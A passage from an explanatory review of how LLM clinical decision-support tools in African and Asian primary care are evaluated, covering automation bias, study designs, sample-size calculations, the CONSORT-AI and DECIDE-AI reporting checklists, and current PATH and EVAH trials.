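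This is better evidence than the training studies offer, because only half of the doctors saw the warnings. But the experiment may overstate how well the warnings work. People wrote the errors, and other LLMs could probably recognise many of them. When a model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one, and the traffic light would then be green. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case warning together, so it cannot show which of them worked.

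Another possible safeguard is for doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Bihorac describes a trial with 70 American physicians in which this made no significant difference to their scores (82%, compared with 85% when the AI went first). Showing the model the physician's diagnoses may also influence its answer. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from that trial, the model's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when the model went first. The advisers in Nairobi and Kano always read the clinician's notes before commenting, so their agreement may partly repeat what the clinician wrote. A clinician who treats it as an independent second opinion will be too confident.

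### From written cases to patients

The Pakistani doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, at least three times as long as clinicians had in Pinggu, and no patients waiting. The trial's registry entry lists time pressure and fatigue among the conditions that can worsen automation bias. But a hurried clinician may instead ignore the advice, as often happened in Pinggu, and wrong advice then does no harm. AI advice is also harder to check in a clinic that lacks the relevant test. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

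Clinicians could be more careful with real patients than with vignettes because the consequences are real, and they can go back and examine the patient. Evidence from real consultations is limited but somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from visits with and without a chatbot's help and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors evidently did not copy the chatbot's text wholesale, but they may have ignored its good suggestions too, and the comparison did not isolate cases in which it was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* gave doctors suggestions as they talked and did find signs of over-reliance.

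Errors would also be rarer in a clinic than in the trial. If advice were wrong 8% of the time and each error still caused a 28-point loss, the average loss would be about 2 points. But each error could do more damage, because a clinician who has seen the tool get the last 20 patients right has less reason to check the next one. In the trial, a doctor who noticed one planted error could become suspicious of the rest.

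A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, came closer to this situation. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
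|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a test that used only correct advice would have missed the difference between them. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy in every group, and most in the least experienced. Clinical officers and CHEWs have less training than the Pakistani doctors, so they may also find it harder to recognise a plausible mistake. They may also benefit more from correct advice. A trial that planted errors with such staff would need a group without AI to show which effect is larger.

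## How the study designs compare

None of the studies in the earlier cases could answer every question a clinic would have about its tool. The last column gives the question each study was best suited to answer.

| Study | Design | Unit assigned | Reference standard | Main outcome | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beede and colleagues, Thailand | Observation and interviews | None | None | Nurses' work with the tool | Why do nurses fail to get a usable result? |
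| Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, Thailand | Prospective accuracy study | None | Panel of retina specialists | Sensitivity and specificity | How often is the reading right? |
| MacPherson and colleagues, Malawi | Randomised trial | Patient | Laboratory tests for tuberculosis | Time to treatment | Do patients start treatment sooner? |
| Wang and colleagues, China | Observation and interviews | None | None | Clinicians' use and opinions | Why do clinicians use or avoid the tool? |
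| Tan and colleagues, Tanzania | Cluster-randomised trial | Health facility | None for diagnosis | Antibiotic prescribing and clinical failure | Can clinicians prescribe less without leaving more children ill? |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya, version 1 | Review of records | None | Doctors' reading of the notes | Harmful and helpful advice | How often does harmful advice reach the notes? |
| Korom and colleagues, Kenya | Comparison of clinicians | Clinician | Doctors' reading of the notes | Errors in care | Do the notes show fewer errors? |
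| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya, version 2 | Cluster-randomised trial | Clinician | Panel's judgement of reported events | Treatment failure within 14 days | Do patients recover better? |
| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | Before-and-after plans for one patient | Order in which doctors rated the plans | On-site doctor and laboratory tests | Errors and expected harm | Does advice improve a plan? |
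| Qazi and colleagues, Pakistan | Vignette trial | Doctor | Known diagnosis of each case | Diagnostic reasoning score | Does wrong advice mislead doctors? |

### The main bias in each design

Observation tends to overstate how well staff use a tool, because people take more care when someone is watching. Clinicians using ePOCT+ in Tanzania seem to have done this. Clinics that volunteer for a study are also probably more enthusiastic than others. Complaints are therefore better evidence than praise, since a nurse who struggles with the software in front of a researcher probably struggles at least as much on an ordinary day.

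Prospective accuracy studies usually overstate a tool's accuracy because of the patients they leave out. Excluding unreadable photographs raises the apparent accuracy, and so does testing only the people the software flags, because the cases it misses are never found. Researchers could also test a random sample of the people it clears, but the sample has to be large. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 2% of people, the software cleared 884 people, two of whom were sick. A random sample of 100 of those cleared would usually include neither.

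Comparing two plans for the same patient makes a small study far more precise. In Kano, the standard error of the change in treatment errors (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) was 1.6 percentage points with 450 patients. If the researchers had compared separate groups, each with errors in about 64% of plans, the same precision would have required

2 × 0.64 × 0.36 / 0.016² = 1,800 patients per group

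or 3,600 in all, before any allowance for clustering. The usual bias favours the advice, because clinicians may be careless with a first draft.

Abaluck and colleagues also repeated their analysis using only the plan that each doctor rated first, which turns the study into an ordinary comparison between patients, and their conclusions did not change much. The doctors who rated the plans had seen test results that the CHEWs never had, so some of the CHEWs' "errors" were only gaps in information. This raises the error rate both before and after the advice, so it should have little effect on the difference between the two.

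A trial that randomises clinicians within shared clinics tends to understate the tool's effect, because clinicians without the tool can learn from those with it. In Nairobi, separate consulting rooms and logins limited this but could not prevent it. If the control clinicians picked up a fifth of the tool's benefit, the measured difference would shrink by a fifth, and the trial would need 1 / 0.8² ≈ 1.56 times as many patients to detect it. If the outcome is the quality of the notes, a bias in the tool's favour may outweigh this understatement, because the tool helps write the notes.

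Randomising whole clinics prevents most of this contamination but leaves fewer units to compare. Antibiotic prescribing differed so much between the 40 Tanzanian facilities (an ICC of 0.3) that the 44,306 consultations gave about as much information about it as 40 / 0.3 ≈ 133 independent ones. The trial could detect a fall of 46 percentage points but would have missed a modest one. With few clinics, chance can also give one arm the sicker patients or the better staff, which may bias the result in either direction. That risk is greater without randomisation, and Kulinkina and colleagues suspected such an imbalance in Rwanda.

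In Malawi, MacPherson's team could randomise individual patients because research staff arranged the extra tests, so clinicians received no advice that could affect how they treated later patients.

Vignette studies usually overstate the benefit of good advice, because the written case contains findings that a hurried clinician might never have collected and the doctor has time to read the AI's reply. They could overstate or understate the effect of wrong advice.

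### How many patients a trial needs

For an outcome that patients either have or don't have, the standard formula for the number of patients per arm is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the rate without the tool and *p*₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

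Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The formula gives

7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.01² ≈ 2,315 per arm

or about 4,630 patients in total. Multiplying by the planned design effect of 1.5 gives about 6,950, and dividing by 0.9 to allow for a 10% loss to follow-up gives about 7,700. The trial aimed for 9,000, from 100 clinicians with about 90 patients each. A common correction for small numbers of events raises 7,700 to about 8,400, and rounding up might explain the rest.

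| Outcome | Rate without and with the tool | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2% and 1% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure | 2% and 1.5% | 36,000 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.37% and 0.24% | 107,000 |

All three rows use the same power, design effect and loss. Halving the difference more than quadruples the number of patients needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. With 9,347 patients in its analysis, the Kenyan trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%. A fall of that size would still be a worthwhile benefit from software that costs 4 cents a patient.

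Recruiting for longer would not have enabled the Penda study to detect the fall to 1.5%. A design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per clinician implies an intracluster correlation (ICC) of 0.5 / 89 ≈ 0.0056. At that value, 100 clinicians who each stay in one arm provide the equivalent of at most about 18,000 independent patients, however many they treat, and detecting the fall takes about 21,600. The figure of 36,000 assumes around 400 clinicians with 90 patients each, but Penda had just over 100.

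Even that may be optimistic, because Stuart and colleagues found a median ICC of 0.016 in primary care trials, nearly three times as high. With that value, the trial would have needed about 12,500 patients to detect even a halving of treatment failure.

Deaths and hospital admissions are the outcomes that matter most, but they are rare in primary care. PATH commissioned two independent academics, Jishnu Das and Sam Watson, to estimate how much larger the trial would have to be to study them. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. The last row of the table gives a similar figure, 107,000, based on the 17 deaths and admissions among 4,654 control patients and the assumption that the tool would prevent a third of them. The Kenyan trial enrolled 10,591 patients in 12 weeks, and at that pace it would take more than two years to enroll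 107,000.

### Substitutes for rare outcomes

Reviewing notes costs little and gives researchers a result for every visit, but the results can improve because clinicians write better notes, even if care stays the same. Four other outcomes avoid this problem but have drawbacks of their own.

Laboratory results can show whether a clinician would have treated a healthy person or missed a sick one, and they don't depend on how well the clinician writes or which doctor rates the plan. But tests exist for only some conditions, and the number of positive results may be tiny. The Kano study had 15 malaria cases, so each case changed the share detected by almost 7 percentage points. A positive malaria test also doesn't prove that malaria caused the fever, since where malaria is common, people can carry the parasite without being ill from it.

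On-site re-examination works for nearly any illness, and the second clinician can notice what the first left out of the notes. It also requires a doctor to see every patient, and these clinics lack doctors, so researchers can do it only in better-staffed places or in a small study. The patient may describe the illness better the second time. And because the doctor takes over the treatment, researchers can't learn what would have happened under the health worker's plan. Re-examination is still more convincing than a review of notes for judging whether advice improves a decision, provided two doctors examine some of the patients so researchers can measure how often the doctors disagree.

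When actors pose as patients, researchers know the correct diagnosis and every clinician sees the same case. The actors can report what the clinician asked and examined, regardless of what the clinician recorded, and because the visits are unannounced, clinicians behave as they ordinarily would. If clinicians manage 35% of cases correctly, the average that Daniels and colleagues found with vignettes, detecting a rise to 45% takes a manageable 750 or so visits before allowing for clustering.

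Actors posing as patients can't imitate a baby with pneumonia, and a blood test will show that they are healthy, so researchers have to choose conditions that a clinician can recognise mainly from the patient's story, such as angina or asthma between attacks. Actors also take up appointments that real patients need, and they cannot show whether treatment works. They are suited to testing whether advice changes clinicians' behaviour, which is how Lin and Yuan plan to use them in Guizhou.

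A single-condition endpoint, such as blood pressure in patients with hypertension, can make a trial much smaller. If systolic blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg between patients, detecting an average improvement of 5 mmHg would take about 840 patients, with the same allowances for clustering and loss. All of them would need to have hypertension, and the Kenyan trial found only 285 people with new hypertension among its 9,347, so a clinic that already treats many people for high blood pressure would be a better site.

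Agweyu and colleagues object that no measure for one disease can capture the value of a tool meant for all of primary care. They are right that better blood pressure would be weak evidence of how well the tool handles a feverish child. Developers could also tune the software to the condition that the trial measures. But a general outcome is not much use either if no feasible trial can detect a change in it. A trial could choose two or three common conditions in advance, measure each properly, and watch for harm among all the other patients.

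### What DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI require

Two checklists set out what researchers should report in clinical studies of AI. DECIDE-AI covers small, early evaluations in which staff use the tool with real patients. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints the 27 DECIDE-AI items, of which 17 are specific to AI and 10 apply to research in general. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomised trials.

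DECIDE-AI requires the most detail on human factors, meaning how people work with the tool. Researchers have to describe how they trained the staff, how often staff used the tool, how it changed the clinic's work, how easy it was to use, and whether staff improved with practice. They should also report how often and why staff disagreed with the tool's advice or changed their minds because of it. On human factors, CONSORT-AI requires researchers to report only what expertise users need, how users handle the tool's input data, and how its output contributed to decisions.

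The DECIDE-AI group considered adding users' trust to its reporting guidelines but left it out because researchers have no accepted way to measure it, according to *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released*. That was sensible, since stated trust only loosely matched behaviour in Pinggu.

Under DECIDE-AI, researchers should explain what they counted as a significant error and how they looked for it. They should also report how often errors occurred, the likely causes, whether anyone could correct them, and how they could have affected patients. User errors and faults in the surrounding software count as well as the model's mistakes, so the slow internet connections in Thailand would belong in the report. CONSORT-AI requires an analysis of the tool's errors or a reason for not doing one. It also calls for an explanation of how researchers handled missing or poor-quality data, which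 would have made the treatment of ungradable photographs explicit.

Both checklists require studies to report the software version. An LLM's name is not enough, because a company can release several versions under one name and a clinic can change its instructions to the model at any time. The Kenyan trial followed CONSORT-AI and reported which release of GPT-4o it used, the model's settings and the full instructions. By contrast, two public records of the Kano study list different models.

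DECIDE-AI also asks researchers to report every change to the tool during the study, with its date, the reason and any effect on the results. Penda made several such changes in its induction month. Experts who helped develop the guideline disagreed about whether researchers should change a tool midway through a study. Changes make the results harder to interpret, but leaving a known fault in place to keep the comparison clean can expose patients to avoidable harm. Penda avoided most of this problem by setting aside a period for changes before the main comparison.

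*Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* (Brey, Gitau and colleagues, 2026) calls standards like CONSORT-AI the minimum. It says evaluations should also measure time and referrals, and report safety separately by place, language and gender. Reports of 65 randomised trials published after CONSORT-AI covered a median of 90% of its items, but often left out the version of the algorithm. Even full compliance only makes a study easier to judge. It doesn't fix limits in the design, such as the Kenyan trial's error analysis, which covered only red alerts.

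### LLM trials in African primary care

As of January 2024, only two published randomised trials of AI for health had taken place in Africa, according to PATH's *Large language models for health equity*. PATH and its partners have since set up linked studies in Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Mateen, Menon and colleagues' *Trials for LLM-supported clinical decisions in African primary healthcare* (2025) comes from this programme. The studies differ most in how far the model's advice can affect patients. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians could act on the advice.

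PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) calls the Rwandan study a "silent" trial, meaning that nobody acts on the AI's output. Menon and colleagues planned to recruit 100 community health workers, half from a district that used the national phone app and half from one that still used paper. Software translates transcripts of their consultations from Kinyarwanda into English for GPT-4, and panels of three doctors judge both the model's referral decisions and the workers' own.

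Because the study compares the model and the worker on the same patients, 800 consultations are enough to detect a difference of about 12 percentage points in correct referrals. But the panel bases its main judgement only on the transcript, which favours the model. A worker who refers a child because the child looks limp, without saying so aloud, may appear to have made a mistake. Translation errors favour the worker, because they affect the model's answers but not the worker's.

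A second analysis partly corrects for this by adding each patient's outcome over the next 5 or 14 days. The study can also compare workers who use the app with those who use paper, but the researchers did not assign the districts at random, so any difference could come from the districts.

In the Nigerian study, health workers receive an LLM's advice before experts check it. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a free phone line that community health extension workers (CHEWs) can call from a basic handset, without internet, to ask the LLM questions. Recruitment began in June 2025, with plans for 100 CHEWs and about 3,000 patient encounters in Kano and Oyo states. Experts read the transcripts the same day. If they find unsafe advice, one of them phones the CHEW, who then has to reach the patient and correct the treatment.

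Having experts review every reply is a responsible way to try a new tool on real patients, but it makes the patients' outcomes hard to interpret. If few come to harm, the reason may be that the model gave good advice or that experts quickly corrected bad advice, and a national service could hardly afford to have an expert read every call. The share of replies that experts flag is therefore a better guide to the model's safety than the patients' health. If experts flagged none in 3,000, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000.

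AIFYA, the Kenyan tool for newborn care, is at an earlier stage. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* followed DECIDE-AI to study the tool's use in two public facilities. These are more like the clinics that most need help than Penda's private network is, but a study of two facilities is better suited to finding practical problems than to measuring whether more babies survive.

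More money is now available for larger trials. Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation have committed $60 million to Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH), which funds evaluations in Africa and Asia. EVAH's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers up to $1 million for studies of 3 to 12 months on how a tool fits into a clinic's work, and up to $3 million for impact studies of 12 to 24 months. EVAH planned to start telling applicants in June 2026 whether they had advanced.

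The longer grants leave time to measure blood pressure or diabetes control, which the Kenyan trial could not do in 14 days. But EVAH wants tools that work across many conditions and rules out single-use ones, so its grantees will have the same difficulty choosing an outcome as Agweyu and colleagues did. Clinics may also have stopped using the model by the time a two-year study ends.

Large rollouts could provide the number of clinics that trials lack. *Horizon 1000* announces $50 million from OpenAI and the Gates Foundation to support AI in African primary care, starting in Rwanda and aiming to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028. If health officials randomly chose half of those clinics to receive a tool first, researchers could compare the two halves until the other half received it. Even with an intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.016, about 36 patients per clinic would be enough to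 detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1.5%.
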